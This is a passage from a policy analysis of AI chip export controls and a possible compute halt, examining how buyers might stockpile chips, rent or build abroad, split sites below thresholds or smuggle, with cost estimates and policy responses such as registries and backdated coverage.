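Congress may soon provide a better test of what readiness costs. If it passes with the annual defense bill, the Chip Security Act would put checks on exported chips without stopping any AI work. But investors have known since at least December 3 that the Act had the support it needed, so share prices should already reflect some of its effect. If negotiators unexpectedly dropped the Act but kept the package's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, the movement in chip designers' shares that day would be better evidence of the cost than any of the events of 2026 so far.

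## Stockpiling chips before controls begin

Chip buyers who fear a halt can order more chips before it happens. When a government announces a control for next year, a chip bought this year becomes more valuable because the buyer may not be able to get one later. Early buying wastes money and can also weaken the control, because more chips are already in warehouses or hidden sites when it begins.

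### When it pays to buy early

Suppose a company will need a chip next year and thinks there is a chance p that a new rule will stop it from buying one by then. Let C be today's price, d the yearly fall in the price of computing and r the cost of a year's financing. Buying now costs an extra (d + r)C, because the company misses next year's lower price and pays interest on a chip that sits unused. The benefit is pS, where S is the value of having the chip, measured by what the company would lose without it. Buying a year early pays when

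pS > (d + r)C.

If d is 30 percent, r is 10 percent and S is 2C, or twice the chip's price, p has to exceed 20 percent. S is the loss from going without the chip, minus what the company would have paid for it next year. If 2C were instead the chip's full value, the loss would be only 1.3C, because the company would keep the 0.7C it had planned to spend, and p would have to exceed about 31 percent.

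The 30 percent matches Alexander's figure for the price of chip performance, and some measurements support it. Anthropic wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the power of AI chips has doubled every two years on average since 2006. At constant chip prices, that would make computing about 29 percent cheaper each year. Anthropic's source, a 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu for the research group Epoch AI, found that computing per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years for the processors common in machine-learning research and every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general, which implies yearly price falls of 28 and 24 percent. At 24 percent, the threshold for early buying drops from 20 to 17 percent. A shortage would lower it further, since prices fall slowly while buyers are queuing. The 10 percent for financing lies between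 the interest CoreWeave pays on most of its debt and the return buyers of its ordinary bonds want.

The same calculation for other periods and other values of S gives the lowest chance of a ban at which early buying pays:

| How early the buyer acts | Extra cost, as a share of the price | S = C | S = 2C | S = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Six months | 21% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
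| One year | 40% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Two years | 72% | 72% | 36% | 7% |

Most companies would therefore wait until a control looked close and then rush to buy. S is low for a company that could rent computing instead and high for a developer that would drop out of the race without new chips. A government planning a secret project might value a chip at ten times its price or more. Chinese developers have particular reason to worry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would widen the gap between American and Chinese computing in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

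The waste could be large even if few buyers rushed. For example, if buyers brought forward 1 percent of the $920 billion AI server market forecast for 2027, they would buy $9.2 billion of equipment a year early and lose about $3.7 billion, more than 30 times the cost of quarterly inspections at 500 data centers. Buyers who used the chips immediately would lose much less. But while Nvidia cannot meet demand, storing chips in warehouses keeps them from other customers who want them.

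### Why hoards lose value, and why a small one can still matter

If the price of computing fell 30 percent a year, the money spent on a chip today would buy about four times as much computing in four years. A buyer who expected a control to last ten years could not store enough chips to cover it. Anthropic cites an estimate that by 2027 countries confined to older chips could pay ten times as much to train models as countries with current ones. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers have increased the computing used for their largest models fivefold a year, and Chinese developers only threefold. If those rates held for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese computing would grow 4.6-fold, despite the chips that Chinese companies had stored or smuggled.

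Chips stay useful for longer than their falling price suggests. According to IFP, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Nvidia's previous generation of chips in December 2025, and older chips have stayed in frontier training for roughly four years. Chips stockpiled just before a two-year halt would therefore still be useful for training when it ended.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of what buying chips early can do. Anthropic notes that it acquired Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States controlled them. Its V3 model, which surprised American officials, took 2,788,000 chip-hours to train on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified for China. A stock of 10,000 H800s could have done that in 12 days. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, cautioned in congressional testimony that the chip-hour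 figure covers only the final successful run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it. A stock of 10,000 chips is enough for a developer that already knows what to train, but one that still has to experiment would need far more.

### What Chinese buyers did before each restriction

Chinese companies had good reason to expect controls on each new chip, because Washington had restricted the one before. According to IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months in 2023 before the United States blocked it. That August the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were worried about new controls and had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia processors. About $1 billion of that was for A800s, a similar modified chip, to be delivered that year, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The rule that blocked the H800 came in October, before the 2024 deliveries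 were due.

Chinese companies next tried to stockpile Nvidia's H20. In April 2025, IFP counted more than $16 billion of pending H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, or about 1.3 million chips, on top of roughly 1 million already in China. The US began requiring a license to export the H20 to China that month. Nvidia later reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter, so most of the ordered chips cannot have arrived before the requirement took effect.

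It is unclear how much of this was stockpiling. The H20 was good at running models, and Chinese demand for that had jumped after DeepSeek's success, so the three companies might have ordered most of the chips anyway. IFP was also arguing for a ban and had reason to stress the size of the order. Estimates of what any one company holds are even less certain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* relies on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that DeepSeek has at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

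The evidence of hoarding is better for memory chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese factories could not yet make at scale. Word of planned American controls leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and IFP says that Huawei used the time to store at least a year's supply. At S = 2C, an 11 percent chance of a ban is enough to justify buying six months early, and a leaked plan makes a ban much more likely than that. IFP thought Huawei had stored enough memory and processor dies (the cut pieces of silicon inside a chip) for about one million of its Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the memory alone would be enough for about 1.6 million.

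Sales of chipmaking machines to China also jumped before controls. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Dutch limits on the company's better machines took full effect in January 2024. ASML said it was filling old orders that it had been too busy to deliver, which would make the timing partly a coincidence. Lithography machines are also better suited to stockpiling than chips because they can work for decades.

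### Measured cases from other fields

None of the chip figures has a comparison group to show what buyers would have done without the threat of controls. Economists have found such comparisons in other cases.

After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama called for stricter gun laws. In *Firearms and Accidental Deaths* (2017), Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight used background checks to estimate that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual in the following months. They also linked the surge to about 60 additional accidental deaths. The Senate rejected the main proposals in April 2013, so the law many buyers had expected never passed. Some buyers probably wanted protection and weren't thinking about the law. Even so, the case is a warning for halt-readiness, because talk of a control was enough to set off a rush to buy.

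In the second case, owners already had what a rule might restrict. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner whose trees attract red-cockaded woodpeckers can lose the right to cut them. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael compared more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003). Owners close to woodpecker colonies were more likely to log, and they cut their trees younger, although no one had announced a date when restrictions would begin. A chip owner who expected inspectors could similarly sell chips or scatter them among small sites before anyone counted them.

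### How much a country could hide before a deal

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed estimate of chip hoarding before a deal. If a competent Chinese effort started a year before an agreement, the forecasters think it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing by the time the agreement began (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median is about 1.5 million before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the hoard, and one branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000.

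Hiding a stockpile would be harder than paying for it. If the price of an H100's worth of computing falls 30 percent a year from $30,000, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would cost about $15 billion in 2029. A government with a high S would pay that even if the chance of a ban were small. But 1.5 million H100s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, and spreading them over 10-megawatt sites would take 150 sites.

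The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently, but enforcement so far gives reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. The Plan A estimate also assumes one year of preparation. Governments usually negotiate for longer, and a country that saw talks coming could start sooner. The forecasters say that many on their team had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

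Readers of the scenario also questioned whether a share this small is safe. One argued that running a human brain takes about one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 delivers one to four petaflops, depending on the precision of the calculation, so 1.5 million of them could in theory do the thinking of millions of brains. The forecasters answer that AI progress depends heavily on computing power, and that a secret project would have far less of it than everyone else. Plan A relies on adding computing power and holds back new algorithms, partly because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data center.

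But Plan A would also require AI research to be public, which would give the secret project any new algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one commenter proposed restricting publication and having American and Chinese researchers monitor each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know of any breakthrough, and each could run it in secret. Hoarded chips are therefore a problem whether research is public or restricted.

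The estimate is more reassuring for Plan A than it would be for a full halt. Under Plan A, declared computing keeps growing. If it doubled every year, a hidden stock equal to 0.75 percent of the total would fall to about 0.1 percent after three years. A halt that also stopped chip production would freeze the total, and the hidden share would shrink only as hidden chips broke. The hidden chips might also be the only ones training anything. At the per-chip speed assumed in the draft treaty's limits, 500,000 perfectly linked H100s would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour.

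### Registering chips that people already own

A control on buying rewards hoarders, because chips they already own become scarcer. A control on use, such as a ban on large training runs, removes most of the reward if it covers every chip whatever its purchase date. A hoarded chip is then worth having only if it stays hidden. If the chance of that is q, the condition becomes

pqS > (d + r)C.

With the earlier numbers and a q of 25 percent, a company would buy a year early only if it thought a ban was at least 80 percent likely. If q fell below 20 percent, hoarding would not be worthwhile even if a ban were certain. With q at 25 percent, a government with S at 10C would hoard at a 16 percent chance of a ban, so registration would deter companies much better than states.

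Registering the chips already installed would cost little. If 10,000 data centers each spent 16 hours on a first inventory, at Commerce's $118 an hour, the total would be $19 million. One inspection of each of the 500 largest would add $28 million at the Congressional Budget Office's rate of pay. Monitoring what the chips do costs much more. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the cost of the first verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. It also estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that owners could declare. The remaining 1 percent is about as large as the hoard that the forecasters worry about.

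Chips held abroad are the hardest to count. Estimates of China's stock vary so widely that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules that would let Washington see who is using cloud companies' chips. Even at home, announcing a registry gives owners time to hide chips. Governments could reduce this by collecting sellers' records before telling owners to register, so that owners who failed to do so would already be on a list.

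### Short notice

Controls that take effect with little warning reduce hoarding because they leave buyers little time to stockpile. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, and it took effect three days later. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the public can comment for 60 days after publication, while the rule is already in force. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that the law on export controls lets the bureau change its rules without prior notice and comment.

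The filing was only a partial surprise. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported work on the rule in late August, and the outlet described the final stage shortly before the filing. With twelve weeks' warning and S at 2C, buying early would be worthwhile at about a 5 percent chance of a ban.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set worldwide limits on chip exports, gave buyers much longer. The Commerce Department published it on January 13, 2025, but did not require compliance until May 15, according to a client note on the legal publishing site JD Supra. Anthropic warned that further delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. The department never enforced the rule, so a buyer who had stocked up four months early would have wasted about 14 percent of the purchase price. Washington also loosened controls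 in January 2026, when it moved from presuming denial to deciding case by case on some chip sales to China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the change could allow sales of about 890,000 chips. Each reversal gives buyers a reason to expect another, which lowers p.

Short notice also has costs. Companies find the mistakes in a rule after it binds them, and a $10 billion data center that sat idle for a month while its owner applied for a license would waste about $208 million. The November rule reduced these costs with a 30-day exemption for some shipments already in transit. Congress and treaty negotiators can't surprise companies anyway, because they work in public for months or years.

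### Backdated coverage

When a government can't avoid giving notice, it can make early buying pointless by applying the new rule to earlier purchases. The November rule partly did this. Data centers that already supplied significant computing to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The rule also made assertions about whether past deployments were legal, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. The law firm told clients to assess their enforcement risk.

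American courts usually allow backdated rules outside criminal law. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that Congress had applied to an earlier sale. The larger cost comes from lost investor trust. A lender who has seen one backdated rule will allow for another, and the loss falls on chips the owner has already bought. If that worry added even 0.1 percentage points to the return investors want on the nine cloud companies' 2026 spending, it would cost about $957 million a year, almost nine times as much as the quarterly inspections.

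Announcing a cutoff date at the start would cost less. A government could declare that any later halt law will cover every chip sold after the announcement, so buyers would know the terms before they paid. Tax committees in Congress often make a bill effective from the date it is announced, so that nobody can avoid it by acting before it passes. Chips sold before the cutoff would still need the registry. The drawback is that, until the law passes, cautious companies may put off ordinary purchases because of a bill that could fail.

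## Moving computing out of reach of controls

A company that expects controls can stockpile chips or put its computing where the controls don't reach. It might build its next data center in another country, rent chips abroad, keep each site too small for the rules to cover, or buy smuggled chips. The times below are rough estimates.

| Response | What moves | Main costs to the mover | How quickly |
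|---|---|---|---|
| Building abroad | New data centers, and occasionally installed chips | Land and power deals, construction, security, delay | One to three years |
| Renting abroad | Data and programs | Rent, queues, less control over the machines | Days to weeks, if chips are free |
| Staying below a threshold | Chips, from one large site to several small ones | Slower training, duplicated staff and security | Months |
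| Smuggling | Chips | Higher prices, legal risk, no support from the maker | Weeks to months |

### Building in another country

A halt would most likely target training, which is also the easiest computing to move because it doesn't need to be near customers. A signal takes at least 78 milliseconds to travel through fiber from Virginia to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Someone talking to a voice assistant might notice that delay, but it makes no difference to a training run inside one building.

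Opening a $10 billion site a year late would cost its owner over $500 million in the Carnegie Endowment's model, while the halt risk in the earlier example would cost $400 million over the four-year life of the chips. A company that could open a year sooner at home should therefore build there, but one choosing between equally ready sites should go abroad. Companies would seldom move chips that are already running, since three idle months would waste about $625 million.

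Malaysia is the usual example of computing that moved because of controls. Its government approved about $92 billion of data-center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the country has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That much power could run 23.5 million H100s, slightly more than all the AI computing in the world at the end of 2025. Most of it must therefore be reserved but not yet used, or be for ordinary computing.

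It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from American controls on chip sales to China. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built because of new American rules. Half is probably closer to an upper limit on the controls' share of the growth than a best estimate. Some Chinese clients run shopping and social media services for customers in the region and would want computing there anyway. Johor also has cheaper land than Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. That pushed builders across the border before Washington first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022.

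The Gulf states are a poor example of computing moving out of reach of controls. They have cheap energy and rich state investors, and since October 2023 they have needed American licenses for advanced chips. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, its growth depended on Washington's permission. Controls probably slowed the growth of data centers in the Gulf more than they encouraged it.

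### Renting chips abroad

Renting is much faster because no hardware moves. A trillion-byte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Renting is also cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model would cost about $5.6 million.

The harder part is finding enough available chips in one place. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's newest chips face limited allocations, queues, cross-border delays and less freedom to customize the machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

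Until November 2026 most of this renting was legal. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that summer that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba.

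Renters also responded quickly as restrictions approached. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Nvidia's overseas cloud partners then faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). On November 12, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) described several Chinese companies trying to rent capacity before Washington acted. BIS filed its rule four days later.

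These reports show that overseas renting is common, but not how much there is in total. A chip registry would also miss this renting unless cloud companies reported who was using the chips.

### Staying below a threshold

The November rule requires a license for a data center anywhere in the world that supplies more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, or $23 million of hardware. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 14 providers, nearly 10,000 in total, without any provider needing a license for its services.

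Those chips would be much less useful for a single large training run, because chips in one run have to exchange data constantly. Connecting the 14 sites could also bring them back under the license requirement, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that these are sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, and it advises operators with several sites to check whether the government would count them together.

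For a company that splits its own chips among many sites, the lost training speed matters more than the extra buildings. Suppose it spreads 10,000 chips, worth $300 million, over 14 sites and keeps one guard on duty at each around the clock. If each site needs five guards at $80,000 a year each, the guards cost $5.6 million a year, compared with $400,000 for one site. If slow links between sites made training 20 percent less efficient, the company would in effect waste $60 million worth of chips.

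Companies change size to avoid rules. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms cluster just below 50 employees, where many labor regulations begin. A low threshold makes such avoidance harder for AI companies, and the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would leave little room for useful training below it. But it would also give governments many more sites to monitor.

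### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers generally obtain chips through intermediaries in third countries and resell them in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing and a third of China's.

The researchers estimated the same total in two ways. In the first, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The cases of the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed made up nearly nine-tenths of these. The researchers then lowered the figure to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected cases. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but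 allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The median estimate from this method was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method multiplied the number of vendors in China by the chips each one might sell, then allowed for buyers who don't use the open market. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. The published estimate is an average of the two methods' results, with more weight on the first.

The two results are close, but both rely heavily on journalists' reports, and averaging narrows the range. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An earlier study, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), extrapolated from known cases to estimate a 2024 total of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 was 169,000 chips, but its second method draws on the CNAS model,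 so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chip smuggling probably grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China, at a Shanghai data center.

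Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the price of computing falls 30 percent a year, a buyer who pays that much is one to two years behind one who pays the normal price. That slows a commercial developer but wouldn't stop a government with a secret project. Stronger enforcement could raise the price further. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit, while BIS had $55 million a year for enforcement, a budget that has since grown to $122 million.

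### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 sought to control where AI chips went worldwide by sorting countries into three tiers (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*). Eighteen close partners could buy freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained effectively barred. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could import a total of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if it adopted similar export controls.

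Hyperscalers could build beyond the national caps if they got government approval and kept to fixed ratios. An American company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing in the United States, and could put no more than 25 percent in middle-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. A company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia.

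The Framework's 50 percent rule would have kept half of American companies' chips within reach of American inspectors, even if those companies had come to fear a halt. But the rule applied only to companies based in the United States, so a foreign competitor could have built elsewhere.

Goujon and colleagues objected that some of the ratios and caps made no market sense and could become obsolete as AI changed, and that the tiers split the European Union's internal market. The rule would also have limited American cloud companies' freedom to expand abroad. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, supporters replied that well over half of the world's AI computing was already in the United States, so the ratios would have little immediate effect. If so, the rule would have cost little at first and more as foreign demand grew.

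The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, after protests from industry and allied governments. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

On November 20, 2026, President Trump returned to the same aim by threatening a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas, without saying how it would work (Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that only about 36 percent of American hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move home, because of users' need for fast responses, foreign regulations and a shortage of power in the United States. That would affect about 10 percent of Malaysia's planned capacity, Xinhua reports. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the November rule, which exempts American-owned companies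 from the new license requirement for five countries, including Malaysia, if they meet monthly reporting requirements (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

### What a country loses by acting alone

How much computing moves depends on how expensive the controls are. A chip registry costs a large data center almost nothing, so few companies would accept a year's delay to move out of its reach. Full monitoring with slower, repeatable software could cost more than that delay, so moving could save money even for a company that doesn't expect a halt. If the software weren't slower, monitoring would cost less than the delay and most companies would stay.

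Suppose controls drove away $36.5 billion of spending that would otherwise have stayed at home, or 5 percent of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. If 60 percent of it paid for chips, Nvidia would still make those sales, and the country would lose about $14.6 billion of spending on buildings, power equipment and other hardware. If annual local taxes were 1 percent of a site's value, the country would also lose $365 million a year in revenue, over three times the cost of quarterly inspections at 500 data centers.

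The government would also know less about computing that moved out of its reach, because its inspectors could no longer enter the sites. The companies most willing to move might be those it most wanted to watch.

A smaller country would risk more. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. If Malaysia required expensive monitoring that its neighbors didn't, builders could choose Thailand or Indonesia instead, and Malaysia couldn't stop them by restricting chips because it doesn't control the supply.

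### How far the chip supply limits escape

The United States is in a stronger position because a company that leaves still needs chips. American firms design most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them with American technology. US export rules therefore cover many chips that never enter the country. Washington could require registration, inspection or a halt license for every chip it allowed a company to buy, wherever the company planned to use it.

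Malaysia's response to the November rule shows how strong this influence is. Within days, its government told data centers to follow the American rules (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). When Washington later blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia moved to tell operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. The Bureau of Industry and Security had warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements.

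China is the main gap in the controls, because a company could avoid American conditions by buying Chinese chips if China made enough to export. In early 2025, Rhodium Group noted press reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its AI production line from 20 to 40 percent. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories. Huawei was building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but none could yet run AI workloads.

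Washington's influence over chips already abroad depends largely on the threat to withhold new ones. That threat is serious while chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, but a worldwide halt to chip production would remove it, because no country could get new chips by cooperating. Governments planning such a halt would need to have inspectors or expiring licenses in place abroad before production stopped.

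### Joint adoption

Controls adopted by several countries leave companies fewer places to go:

| Response | One host country acts alone | The United States acts alone | The United States and China act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building abroad | Easy | Possible with a license or Chinese chips | Hard, since both chip suppliers set conditions |
| Renting abroad | Easy | Hard above the license threshold | Hard if cloud companies report customers |
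| Staying below a threshold | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Smuggling | Unnecessary | Profitable | Less profitable, but still useful for a secret project |

Countries that stay outside an agreement gain more as others join, because they attract the companies that want to leave member countries. Tax havens have a similar incentive to hold out. May Elsayyad and Kai Konrad (2012) argue in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* that closing havens one at a time can make the remaining ones richer and harder to close. An AI agreement that recruited host countries one by one could have the same problem.

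To stop companies from avoiding controls by moving their computing abroad, governments could tie the rules to the chip or the company. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries endorsed in 2021, is designed to let a parent company's government collect the difference when a foreign subsidiary pays less than 15 percent, so the company gains little by moving its profits. The November rule similarly depends on where a cloud customer has its headquarters, so moving the work from Thailand to Europe doesn't avoid it.

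If the United States and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines agreed on common conditions, they could cover most new data centers outside China without persuading every host country. They would not need China's consent, but China would have good reason to expand its own chip production and keep buying smuggled chips. An agreement with China would cover chips made there and give Chinese officials a reason to stop smuggling, provided they were not running a secret project themselves. But it would take longer to negotiate, which would give buyers more time to hide chips.
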